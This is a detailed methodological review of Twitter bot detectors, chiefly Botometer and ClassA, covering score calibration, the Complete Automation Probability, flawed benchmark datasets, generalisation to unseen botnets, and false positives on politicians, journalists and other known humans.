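Version 4 could check at most 43,200 accounts a day with one set of access keys, because it needed tweets and mentions for each account. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) built BotometerLite, which needs only the profile and can check about 8.6 million accounts a day under the same limit. Twitter attached a copy of the author's profile to every tweet it supplied, so BotometerLite can score accounts in an old collection as they were when the tweets were collected.

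Its twenty features closely resemble ClassA's nineteen. They include the numbers of friends, followers and tweets, and how fast each has grown over the account's lifetime. One new feature measures how plausible a handle is. It is based on how often each pair of characters occurs in more than two million handles, so a random string gets a low value.

Unlike ClassA, BotometerLite doesn't use an account's age as a feature in its own right. The ages in a dataset depend on when it was collected, which has nothing to do with how bots behave, and including age made the detector less accurate. Age came second in the Pisa group's ranking, but some of its apparent value there may also come from the timing of data collection, since the group bought all its fake accounts in a single month.

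The researchers also found that more training data could make a detector worse. They had eight labelled datasets and trained a random forest on each of the 247 combinations that contained both humans and bots. They then ranked the forests by cross-validation, by performance on four unseen datasets, and by agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. The top-ranked forest used only five of the eight datasets and did better on all four unseen datasets than the forest trained on all eight, probably because different researchers had labelled similar accounts differently.

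BotometerLite's features take little computation, but they made it less accurate than version 3 on harder accounts. Its AUC for separating self-declared bots from verified users was 0.99, compared with 0.92 for version 3. On a set of Italian accounts that retweeted heavily, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for version 3. On the random accounts, the rank correlation between the two detectors was 0.60 (1 would mean they ranked the accounts in the same order). An account can therefore get a high score from one detector and a low score from the other, so a study that reports "Botometer scores" needs to name the version.

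### English and language-independent scores

The content and sentiment features are designed for English tweets. A program that looks for English verbs and rates English words for happiness produces meaningless numbers from German text. Varol and colleagues noticed that their detector also tended to give high scores to people who tweeted in several languages.

Botometer therefore returns two overall scores. One uses all the features, and the other, the language-independent score, comes from a separate classifier trained without the language features. The website chooses between them based on the language of most of the tweets it samples, according to *Botometer V4* (2020), an announcement by CNetS, the Indiana research centre behind the tool. Researchers who used the API had to choose for themselves.

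Botometer's English and language-independent scores aren't on a common scale. If a study used the English score for British accounts and the language-independent score for German ones, a difference between the averages could come from the classifiers rather than the accounts. Dropping accounts in other languages avoids this, but the results then apply only to English speakers.

### From a score to a probability

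Early users often misread the score as a probability, or took 0.3 to mean that an account was 30% automated. For version 3, Yang and colleagues made three changes to discourage such readings.

Botometer's developers first recalibrated the scores. Most raw scores fell near the middle of the range, so users thought Botometer was unsure about nearly every account. The recalibration spread the scores out without changing their order, so the AUC stayed the same. The website also began to show scores from 0 to 5, so that users would not mistake them for probabilities. For users who wanted a probability, the developers added the Complete Automation Probability (CAP).

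A recalibrated score can't serve as that probability, because the training data were roughly half bots and half humans. On Twitter bots are rarer, so a given score is weaker evidence than the training data suggest. Bayes' rule corrects for this:

$$P(\text{Bot} \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid \text{Bot})\,P(\text{Bot})}{P(S \mid \text{Bot})\,P(\text{Bot}) + P(S \mid \text{Human})\,(1 - P(\text{Bot}))}$$

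Here $P(\text{Bot} \mid S)$ is the CAP, the probability that an account with score $S$ is a bot. $P(S \mid \text{Bot})$ and $P(S \mid \text{Human})$ describe how common that score is among bots and among humans. The developers estimated both by fitting smooth curves to the scores of labelled accounts. $P(\text{Bot})$ is the prior, the assumed share of bots among all accounts. Botometer sets it at 0.15, the upper end of the same group's earlier estimate that 9% to 15% of active accounts were bots.

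For example, suppose that 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots and 850 are human, and that 34% of the bots and 1.5% of the humans score in a certain narrow range. That range then contains about 51 bots and 12.75 humans, so its CAP is 51 / (51 + 12.75) = 0.80.

### Changing the prior

A prior of 0.15 is a guess about Twitter as a whole. It will be too low for a batch of suspicious accounts and probably too high for the staff of a university. Yang and colleagues therefore suggested that users could supply their own prior.

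If a sample contains 500 bots and 500 humans, and the percentages are the same as before, 170 bots and 7.5 humans fall within the range. The probability that an account in the range is a bot is then 170 / 177.5, or about 0.96.

A researcher who has only the CAP can get the same answer by working with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If $c$ is the published CAP, $p$ the new prior and $c'$ the corrected probability, then

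$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{0.15/0.85}$$

A CAP of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. Raising the prior from 0.15 to 0.50 multiplies the odds by 5.67, to 22.7, which corresponds to a probability of 22.7 / 23.7 = 0.96.

De Nicola and colleagues used a different correction when they compared Botometer with ClassA and other feature sets. They knew the share of bots in each of their datasets, so they multiplied the CAP by that share and divided by 0.15. In the example this gives 0.80 × 0.50 / 0.15 = 2.67, which can't be a probability. The number of bots in the range correctly rises from 51 to 170, but it is still divided by the old total of 63.75, which should also change because the sample now has more bots and fewer humans.

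| Share of bots in the sample | Corrected probability for a CAP of 0.80 | Result of multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 2.67 |

The mistake probably did little harm to their results. Within one dataset, every CAP is multiplied by the same number, so the accounts stay in the same order. De Nicola and colleagues also passed the multiplied CAPs to learning algorithms, which could learn a suitable cut-off. The mistake would matter to anyone who read the multiplied CAP as a probability, applied a fixed cut-off to it or compared it between datasets.

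In version 4, the CAP applies to accounts with a given score or higher, whereas in version 3 it applied only to accounts with that score. Researchers often want to know what share of their labels will be right if they call every account above a cut-off a bot, and the version 4 CAP estimates this share. The conversion between priors works for both definitions, as long as the published figure assumes a prior of 0.15.

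*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists, gives the example of a score of 0.96, or 4.8 on the website's scale, with a CAP of 90%. This means that 90% of the accounts scoring at least 0.96 are bots and 10% are human. The tutorial calls the 10% a false positive rate, but it is the share of "bot" labels that are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of human accounts labelled as bots, would be far lower. The example also shows how conservative the CAP is, since many studies count every account that scores above 0.5 as a bot.

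### What the developers advise

According to the developers, an account that scores 0.7 is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, but the two scores show little else. An account that scores near 0.5 may mix bot-like and human behaviour, for example when one person uses a script to run many accounts but writes the posts by hand. A high score does not show that an account is deceptive or malicious. In *Botometer 101* the developers also object to people using the tool to dismiss opponents as bots, because any classifier mislabels some accounts.

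Scores also go out of date. The developers tracked one account that tweeted about 16 times a week from September 2020 to November 2021, and its score went up and down throughout. At that rate, the 200 tweets behind each score cover about twelve weeks, so those used in January had all been replaced by May. The developers advise researchers to run Botometer straight after collecting tweets, before accounts change or disappear.

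Botometer's developers mainly recommend comparing groups of accounts instead of judging individual ones. As a demonstration, they collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a bot-score cut-off of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but a cut-off of 0.7 reversed the result. This happened because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. Both results correctly describe these small samples, but a study that reported only one of them would mislead its readers.

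The developers therefore advise plotting all the scores before choosing a cut-off. Ideally, researchers should label some of their own accounts by hand, check that Botometer works on them, and pick the cut-off that limits the errors they most want to avoid. If they can't, they should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. In their 2023 guide, Yang and colleagues say the best solution is to train a new classifier on accounts from the setting under study, but they accept that this often isn't feasible.

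Ordinary users were more confident. In 2018 the Indiana group surveyed 731 visitors to the Botometer website. More than 80% found the scores easy to understand, and a similar share thought the tool was accurate. But the respondents were mostly keen users, and people who find a score easy to understand can still misread it, as the earlier confusion about probabilities had shown.

### After Twitter closed its data access

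All versions up to this point depended on fresh data from Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and by mid-2023 researchers had lost access to its API. The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), the Indiana University centre that runs Botometer, signed two open letters against the decision. In its *Annual Report 2022-2023*, OSoMe wrote of its work on bots and voters that "this kind of research is no longer possible on Twitter". *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) is a self-described eulogy for the research that the API had supported.

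The centre now lists two related Indiana tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as archived and unavailable. BotAmp compared the level of bot activity in two sets of tweets, and BotSlayer looked for coordinated campaigns. Botometer is still available in a reduced form called Botometer X. According to the documentation for *botometer*, OSoMe's official software package, Botometer X looks up scores that the centre calculated from data collected before June 2023, and fetches nothing from Twitter. The centre opened an API for these scores in June 2024, and users no longer need a developer account with X.

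Each result contains a score, the date it was calculated, and the account's ID and handle, but no CAP or scores for types of bot. In the documentation's sample output, the observatory's own account has a score of 0.21, dated 25 May 2023. The scores come from BotometerLite, so they aren't comparable with the version 3 and 4 scores in most published studies. Looking up accounts by ID is safer than by handle, since handles can change owners.

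As of late 2026, the university's data catalogue still lists the service as publicly available. According to its entry for the *Botometer Pro Api*, users can calculate new scores if they provide the data themselves. This mainly helps researchers who kept old collections of tweets or can pay for new ones.

Bots have changed since the archive closed. In 2023 OSoMe found a network of more than a thousand fake accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts could be identified by how they interacted with one another, but the best available detectors of machine-written text couldn't tell them from humans. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) says language models make bots better at imitating people, which adds to the existing difficulty of detecting bots unlike those in the training data. Botometer X can still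 help with research on Twitter before June 2023, but an archived score is no evidence of who or what runs an account today.

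## Tests on labelled datasets

The Botometer and ClassA groups each tested their own detector mainly on data they had chosen, so their accuracy figures can't show which set of features works better. De Nicola and colleagues compared the two detectors on the same accounts. One of the three researchers, Marinella Petrocchi, had also worked on ClassA. Their study came out in 2021 and used data from July 2020. A copy posted online in June 2025 has no newer data, so it isn't evidence about today's bots.

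### ClassA and Botometer on the same accounts

The researchers built five tests from six public datasets. Two tests used 642 bots from Botwiki, a site that collects creative bots whose owners openly identify them as bots. One combined these bots with 4,375 celebrities, and the other with 1,919 accounts that Twitter had verified. A third test combined 217 bought followers with the same verified accounts. The last two tests each used a single dataset that contained both bots and humans. One dataset had 9,507 accounts that tweeted about shares, and the other had 611 Italian accounts that retweeted heavily. Some of the bots in these two datasets worked together, for example by retweeting posts about small companies in large numbers.

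The researchers collected four kinds of input for each account. The first was ClassA's fifteen profile features. The second was ClassB's four features, which are the shares of an account's tweets that contain a hashtag, contain a link, contain a mention, or are retweets. The third was the language-independent CAP from Botometer version 3, which the researchers multiplied by their own correction. The fourth was the share of an account's latest 400 tweets that came from unofficial apps, which professionals often use to automate posting.

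Five learning algorithms were trained on each kind of input and tested by cross-validation. The table gives the AUC for the random forest, which performed best for ClassA in every test.

| Test | ClassA | ClassB | Botometer's CAP | Unofficial apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared bots and celebrities | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Declared bots and verified accounts | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.973 |
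| Bought followers and verified accounts | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.885 | 0.600 |
| Accounts that tweet about shares | 0.882 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.643 |
| Accounts that retweet heavily | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.571 | 0.543 |

Every method found the declared bots, which don't try to hide. The type of app was almost useless for detecting bought followers (the forest caught 3% of them), because they don't post through third-party apps. On the heavy retweeters, Botometer did little better than guessing. A detector built for this kind of bot, using the timing of retweets, did best, with an MCC of 0.757. ClassB came second, with 0.658 for its best classifier.

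These results don't show that fifteen profile features contain more information than Botometer's thousand. For ClassA, the forest received all fifteen features and learned, separately for each test, how they differed between that test's bots and humans. For Botometer, it received only a score from a detector already trained on other accounts, so it could only learn cut-offs for that score. When De Nicola and colleagues picked the best cut-off for each test instead of using learning algorithms, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of humans labelled correctly) changed by less than 0.01.

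On the accounts that tweeted about shares, the CAP had a higher information gain than any single ClassA feature. ClassA beat the CAP on these accounts with random forests, but the CAP did better with three of the other four algorithms, and ClassA's AUC fell as low as 0.673.

A fairer comparison would retrain a classifier on Botometer's own features each time. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) came close to this by testing 35 detectors on nine datasets. On one of these, TwiBot-20, which has 11,826 labelled accounts, ready-made Botometer classified 53.1% of the test accounts correctly. A classifier that used the features of Varol and colleagues, Botometer's developers, and was trained on TwiBot-20 itself classified 78.7% correctly. The second system is a reimplementation and differs in other ways, but a gap of more than 25 points suggests that training on the right accounts matters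 more than the choice between the two sets of features. Researchers without labelled accounts can't do that training, though, and Botometer's main attraction for them was its ready-made score.

The best cut-offs in the study by De Nicola and colleagues were also surprisingly low. Converted back from the study's multiplied scores to published CAPs, they were about 1.8% for telling declared bots from celebrities, about 0.6% for the heavy retweeters, and about 10%, the highest, for accounts that tweeted about shares. A cut-off of 50% would have caught fewer bots, and finding the best cut-offs required the labels.

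### Which accounts were left to test

The study included only accounts with at least 400 tweets, which matters most for the bought followers. Of the 1,088 in the original dataset, 699 still existed in July 2020, and 401 of those had tweeted fewer than 100 times. The 217 that met the threshold had escaped suspension and tweeted unusually often for fake followers.

With ClassA, the forest detected 73% of these 217 fakes. When the researchers removed some of the verified accounts, so that fakes made up 40% of the data, it detected 85%. They concluded that fake followers had become better disguised than the ones Cresci and colleagues bought in 2013. That may be true, but the study had already excluded most of the fake followers that barely tweet, which are the easiest to recognise.

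The ClassB result for bought followers is less reliable than it looks. The AUC was 0.75 with a minimum of 300 tweets and above 0.9 with a minimum of 400, although the second test had only twelve fewer fake accounts. The researchers say that performance drops when there are fewer tweets, but this doesn't explain why it hardly changed between minimums of 100 and 300.

Three of the five tests also took their humans and bots from different sources. A classifier that separates celebrities from Botwiki's bots may have learned to recognise fame, since celebrities have far more followers than a hobbyist's bot. It might then misclassify an ordinary person with 80 followers. ClassA had its lowest AUCs, 0.882 and 0.841, in the two tests where humans and bots came from the same source. These are probably the better guide to how it would perform in practice.

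### Benchmarks that one question can sort

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that the same problem affects most of the field's data. They collected the datasets researchers usually use to test bot detectors, and on each one trained a small decision tree that used at most four questions per account. They compared each tree's accuracy with the best published result for that dataset.

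| Dataset | Where the accounts came from | Share with the commoner label | Questions | Small tree | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | Bought followers, spambots, and people who tweeted about earthquakes | 0.76 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Midterm-2018 | Hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 0.84 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| TwiBot-20 | The network around well-known users | 0.56 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
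| PAN-2019 | Mostly a mixture of older datasets | 0.50 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Caverlee-2011 | The honeypot accounts used to train early Botometer | 0.54 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Cresci-2015 | The accounts behind ClassA | 0.63 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Feedback-2019 | Accounts that Botometer's users reported as misclassified | 0.73 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Stock-2018 | Accounts that tweeted about shares | 0.53 | 3 | 0.80 | None found |
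| Gilani-2017 | A sample of Twitter's live stream | 0.57 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Yang-2013 | Accounts that did or didn't post known malicious links | 0.91 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| RTbust-2019 | Italian accounts that retweeted heavily | 0.51 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

On Cresci-2017, one of the most widely used labelled datasets, the best detector is a neural network that uses the text of tweets. A decision tree that checks only whether an account has used the word "earthquake" classifies 98% of the accounts correctly. This works because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for details. Anyone who answered went into the dataset as a human. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), written jointly by researchers behind Botometer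 and ClassA in reply to critics, confirms where these accounts came from.

TwiBot-20 has a similar flaw. Its creators started with well-known users, most of them verified, and worked outwards through the network. They hired people to label the accounts and discarded those the labellers disagreed on too much, but automatically labelled every verified account as human. A decision tree that uses only verification status scores 0.82. In Caverlee-2011, many accounts can be classified correctly by their creation date, because the honeypots attracted spammers over about eight months and few spam accounts survive for long.

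Cresci-2015 is the most relevant row for ClassA because it is the dataset behind the nineteen features. Three questions about each account are enough to classify it with 98% accuracy, so the near-perfect cross-validation results are weaker evidence for the features than they seem. The low score on RTbust-2019 is partly due to how that dataset was labelled. Its labellers looked for suspicious timing in retweets, and Hays and colleagues had no timing data.

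A small decision tree can succeed either because bots are easy to recognise in general or because each dataset has its own accidental difference between bots and humans. In the first case, a detector trained on one dataset would also work on the others.

### Bots from a botnet the detector hasn't seen

In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) had already tested this with botnets, which are groups of bots under common control. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots from about twenty sources. These included 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, and 500,000 "bursty bots" that posted a few links to blacklisted sites soon after they were created and then stopped posting. To collect human accounts, they started from one real user and followed chains of friends, assuming that people rarely follow bots.

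The researchers trained a classifier on thirty features of the profile and tweets. It was right 97.8% of the time with up to 30,000 accounts from each source, and 93.9% of the time with exactly 500 from each of the larger sources. They then left one source at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on the bots from that source, a method they called Leave One Botnet Out. Averaged over thirteen sources, the classifier caught only 57.5% of the bots when trained on 500 accounts per source, and 54.9% when trained on up to 30,000.

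The published comparison is between the 57.5% and an average of 94.3% for a classifier trained on every source. The second figure barely varies from source to source, so it is probably the accuracy over all accounts, including humans. In a further experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison, the researchers added some bots from the missing source to the training data and measured the share of that source's other bots that the classifier detected. The average rose from 58% with no added bots to 80% with 16 and 92% with 256.

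The table shows eight of the sources. The researchers checked up to 1,000 accounts from each source, and the last column gives the share that scored above 0.5 on Botometer.

| Source | Caught with no examples | With 16 examples | With 256 examples | Botometer above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters of the Talnts app | 1% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Spammers with links to scam sites | 2% | 26% | 82% | 98% |
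| Spammers with job offers | 4% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 99% | 100% | Not tested |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 64% | 70% | 95% | 11% |
| Accounts caught by the detector DeBot | 87% | 88% | 93% | 8% |
| Bought followers from one shop | 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Bursty bots | 97% | 98% | 100% | 3% |

Botometer and the new classifier failed on different bots. Botometer recognised nearly all the spammers and bought followers, which came from Pisa group collections that its developers also used for training. It missed nearly all the bursty bots, which have no friends or followers and only a few tweets, and so provide little data for most of its thousand features. A detector's performance on a botnet seems to depend largely on whether it was trained on similar bots.

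The classifier caught 90% of bought followers when their shop was left out of training, well above the 57.5% average for unseen botnets, but the test probably wasn't fair. The collection has a source called "fake followers" with 721 accounts, and three shops with 33, 64 and 624. The three shops also add up to 721, so the researchers seem to have included the same accounts twice. If so, when they left out the largest shop, its bots stayed in the training data as "fake followers". Without these two sources, the average for unseen botnets falls to 52%.

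The test also measures only the share of bots that a classifier catches, so a classifier that called every account a bot would score 100%. DeBot, which supplied some of the test accounts, is itself a detector that looks for accounts posting in synchrony, and its labels may be wrong. Botometer's 8% detection rate on these accounts therefore shows that the two detectors disagree, but not which is right. In a study of the 2018 US midterm elections that De Nicola and colleagues describe, Schuchard and Crooks ran Botometer, DeBot and a third detector, Bot-hunter, on the same accounts. At least one detector flagged about 254,000 accounts, but all three flagged only eight of them.

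A few labelled examples can restore detection, which is encouraging for researchers who can label some accounts themselves. Sixteen examples were enough to catch 95% of the job spammers and 99% of the Star Wars bots, which suggests that the bots within each group were nearly identical. The spammers with links to scam sites were more varied, and sixteen examples raised the share caught to only 26%.

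### Bots from a dataset the detector hasn't seen

Hays and colleagues ran a similar test on whole datasets, so their results also include errors on human accounts. They trained a random forest on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. The forest used only the numbers of followers, friends, tweets and lists, because nearly every dataset has these.

The forest's balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.83 on accounts from the datasets it was trained on. On the dataset left out of training, it was between 0.52 and 0.57 in six of ten cases; guessing would give 0.50. The forest did well when the left-out dataset was Cresci-2015 (0.83), Cresci-2017 (0.84) or Midterm-2018 (0.77), but the two Cresci datasets contain the same bought followers, so neither was really new to a forest trained on the other.

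Some random forests trained on one dataset did worse than guessing when tested on another. This can happen when a pattern reverses between datasets. If the bots in the first dataset tweet constantly and the humans rarely do, a forest will learn to label active accounts as bots. It will then misclassify nearly every account in a dataset where the bots are fake followers that never tweet and the humans tweet often.

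Hays and colleagues didn't test Botometer itself, and a detector with only four features is weaker than Botometer. They argue that a more powerful algorithm would be unlikely to help, since simple rules already capture most of the useful information in each dataset. Their result applies more directly to ClassA, which relies heavily on the same four counts. It suggests that a ClassA classifier trained on one kind of bot may be useless for detecting another, though the same features could work well after retraining.

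### Specialised classifiers

Botometer's developers introduced the separate forests of version 4 to deal with unfamiliar bots. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had trained single forests on one of four datasets and tested them on another. Recall fell more than precision, because many bots from the new dataset got low scores.

As with recall, F-measure rose much more when averaged over the six test datasets (from 47% to 73%) than on the pooled accounts (from 73% to 77%). The average gives a dataset with 27 bots the same weight as one with more than 7,000, so it reflects results on small and unusual datasets more than the pooled figure does. Nearly three quarters of the pooled accounts come from a single dataset of accounts that tweet about shares.

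Two of the test datasets share bots from Botwiki with the training data, but this overlap doesn't account for all of version 4's gain over version 3. When the developers left Botwiki out of training, version 4 still did better than version 3 on both datasets, with F-measures of 0.84 and 0.80.

The separate forests also make it easier to add a new kind of bot. Version 3 was trained on more than 67,000 accounts, so a few hundred new ones had little influence when the developers retrained it. In version 4, they could train an extra forest on the new bots alone and leave the others unchanged. They tested this by adding the accounts that volunteers had labelled for version 2, 50 at a time. Version 4 needed fewer examples than version 3 to reach the same performance.

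After these tests, the developers added most of the test accounts to the public version's training data. This was sensible, as it meant the detector was trained on more kinds of bot, but nobody tested the released version on those datasets as unseen data.

Hays and colleagues doubt that sorting bots by type solves the problem, because a simple model can tell which dataset bots of the same type came from. A decision tree with a single question could tell the fake followers in Cresci-2015 from those that the Indiana group published in 2019, with 97% accuracy. For spammers, a tree with four questions picked the right dataset out of seven, also with 97% accuracy, although its balanced accuracy was 0.75. If the datasets were samples of one general type, they should be hard to tell apart. A random forest trained on these bots may therefore recognise a few particular batches but be poor at recognising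 fake followers or spammers in general.

The objection is serious, but it doesn't prove that the forests fail on new bots. Fake followers from 2013 and 2019 could differ in some obvious way and still be distinguishable from humans because both have few followers. Testing the released detector on data that its developers haven't used would show whether it fails on new bots.

### Botometer on newer datasets

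The two TwiBot datasets offer such a test. Feng (2021) built TwiBot-20 to cover a wider range of bots and humans than earlier datasets, and found that existing detectors performed worse on it than in their published results. Feng and colleagues then released TwiBot-22, which has a million accounts, and tested 35 detectors on it, including ready-made Botometer, presumably version 4.

Botometer classified 94.2% of accounts correctly on Cresci-2017, part of which was in its training data. Its accuracy was between 69% and 73% on the heavy retweeters, the live-stream sample and the accounts tweeting about shares, all of which the developers had also used for training by then. On TwiBot-20 its accuracy was 53.1%, whereas labelling every account a bot would have been correct for about 56%. On TwiBot-22 its accuracy was 49.9%.

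These are accuracies at a single cut-off, so they may make Botometer look worse than it was. The very low cut-offs in the study by De Nicola and colleagues suggest that a different one might have suited the new accounts better. An AUC would have shown whether Botometer at least ranked the accounts correctly. Its accuracy on Cresci-2015 was only 57.9%, which is odd because Echeverría and colleagues had found that it gave high scores to at least 95% of the bought followers from the same collection. By 2022 these accounts were at least nine years old, and many had probably disappeared or changed hands, which would affect a detector that looks up accounts in their current state.

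Experts labelled only 1,000 of the accounts in TwiBot-22, and software labelled the rest. The software combined eight hand-written rules, based on features such as spam words and verified status, with the outputs of seven classifiers trained on the experts' labels. Its labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the accounts set aside for checking. A detector's score on TwiBot-22 therefore mostly measures its agreement with other detectors.

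The way TwiBot-22 was labelled may have affected its ranking of detectors. Feng and colleagues found that the best detectors were graph neural networks, which learn from an account's links to other accounts as well as from the account itself. The top three, with accuracies of 78.4% to 79.7%, used the same three designs that had helped to produce the labels. Graph-based detectors also took the top five places on TwiBot-20, which people labelled, so their advantage is probably real, but TwiBot-22 is weak evidence for it.

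The accuracies on TwiBot-22 are hard to interpret. By the published counts, 86% of its accounts are human, so a program that labelled every account human should score 86%, more than any of the 35 detectors. Several of the weakest scored just over 70%. Perhaps the test accounts included a larger share of bots than the whole dataset, although the researchers say they split the dataset randomly.

To test more directly how detectors perform on new data, Feng and colleagues picked ten communities within TwiBot-22, trained detectors on one and tested them on the others. A graph neural network again had the best average. Another graph neural network had beaten the classifier of Echeverría and colleagues by 3.8 percentage points on TwiBot-22 as a whole, but it scored 2.6 points lower than that classifier when both were tested on communities they had not been trained on. The same software labelled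 all ten communities, so this test is easier than one on a dataset that someone else has collected and labelled.

Both sides of the argument can find a dataset that supports their view. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that it is easy to pick examples that make any detector look bad, and the earthquake question shows that it is just as easy to make one look good. In a joint reply published in a journal in 2025, the two tools' developers (Cresci and colleagues) similarly criticise exaggerated results in bot research and fallacious arguments from both its supporters and its opponents.

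## Checks on accounts whose owners are known

Most labelled datasets depend on somebody's judgement about which accounts are bots. Researchers can check Botometer in two ways that depend less on such judgements. One is to run it on the accounts of people whose identity is beyond doubt, such as members of a parliament, and measure the share it labels as bots, which is the false positive rate. The other is to find out who runs the accounts that Botometer labelled as bots in a real study, which gives the share of "bot" labels that are wrong.

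### Politicians and declared bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) gave Botometer an easy test by choosing mostly accounts that anyone could quickly identify as human or bot. The humans included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots included 928 that openly declare themselves, many of them from Botwiki, and 27 that tweet in German. The researchers added 2,161 accounts that Varol and colleagues' volunteers had labelled, which Botometer's developers had also used for training. A program requested a new score for each account from version 3 every midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019 and collected 374,724 scores.

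The table gives the AUC for both of Botometer's overall scores.

| Accounts compared | Language-independent score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and declared bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Humans and bots labelled by volunteers | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| German politicians and declared bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| German politicians and German-language bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| All accounts | 0.85 | 0.88 |

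The first and third rows use the same 928 bots, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.77 must come from the politicians. Botometer gave German legislators more bot-like scores than it gave American legislators. The English score did worst when both the politicians and the bots tweeted in German. It did better when only the politicians tweeted in German, perhaps because its language features partly separated German from English instead of humans from bots.

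Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then applied a cut-off of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used in a study of German party followers. They reweighted the accounts so that 15% were bots, the share that Botometer's developers assume for Twitter. Across all the accounts, 41% of those labelled as bots were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the real bots. In the test on German politicians and declared bots, 76% of the accounts labelled as bots were human, and Botometer missed about 90% of the real ones. Results were similar with a cut-off of 0.25 on the CAP, Botometer's estimate of the probability that an account is a bot. Humans made up 45% of the accounts labelled as bots across all accounts and 70% in the German test.

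Botometer mislabelled only a small share of the humans, even though 41% of its bot labels were wrong. In a sample of 100,000 accounts with 15,000 bots, a recall of 20% means that Botometer caught 3,000 bots. If those make up 59% of its bot labels, it also labelled about 2,100 humans as bots, which is 2.5% of the 85,000 humans. If it had caught 80% of the bots with the same number of false positives, 85% of its bot labels would have been right. The share of wrong labels therefore depends heavily on how well Botometer recognises creative bots that don't hide, and it might do better on spammers like those in its training data.

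Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might automate part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found automation in one account, where the politician's Facebook posts also appeared. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts and had not tweeted during the test.

### Nobel laureates, journalists and members of Congress

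*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports tests on more groups of real people, with the more common cut-off of 0.5.

| Group | Date of test | Labelled as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
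| Female directors | May 2019 | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

In the same month, Botometer missed 36% of a list of bots from *New Scientist* and 60.7% of the bots on Botwiki.

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the rate for Congress fell from 47% to 0.4% because the developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. Botometer also moved from version 2 to version 3 in May 2018, between the two tests, and the recalibrated scores could also have lowered the rate. In either case, the 0.4% is a poor guide to the rate for other accounts, since the other groups had rates at least 26 times higher. The AUC of 0.93 for US politicians comes from the same spring and may be too high for the same reason.

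In their joint reply to critics, Cresci and colleagues object that social media teams typically manage public figures' accounts, so these accounts don't represent ordinary users. This objection is reasonable for members of Congress but applies less well to the staff of a news agency, who mostly write their own tweets, though journalists are hardly typical users either.

### Looking up the accounts behind the labels

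Lists of well-known people can't show how Botometer performs in an actual study, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts it had flagged in two settings.

Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the German parties' Twitter followers were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019, 270,572 of the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once (51.8%) scored above the same cut-off of 0.76. The followers are unlikely to have changed that much in 20 months. By then, the recalibration in Botometer's version 3 had spread the scores out, so 0.76 was probably a much easier cut-off to exceed than in 2017.

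Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and inspected every 2,500th, 109 in total. They read each account's tweets and checked when it posted, which apps it used, and how it interacted with other users. They judged none of the 109 to be a bot. More than 20% had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help in 2017.

They conclude from this that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero. But a sample of 109 can't rule out a small number. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts (about 7,300) were bots, a random sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty.

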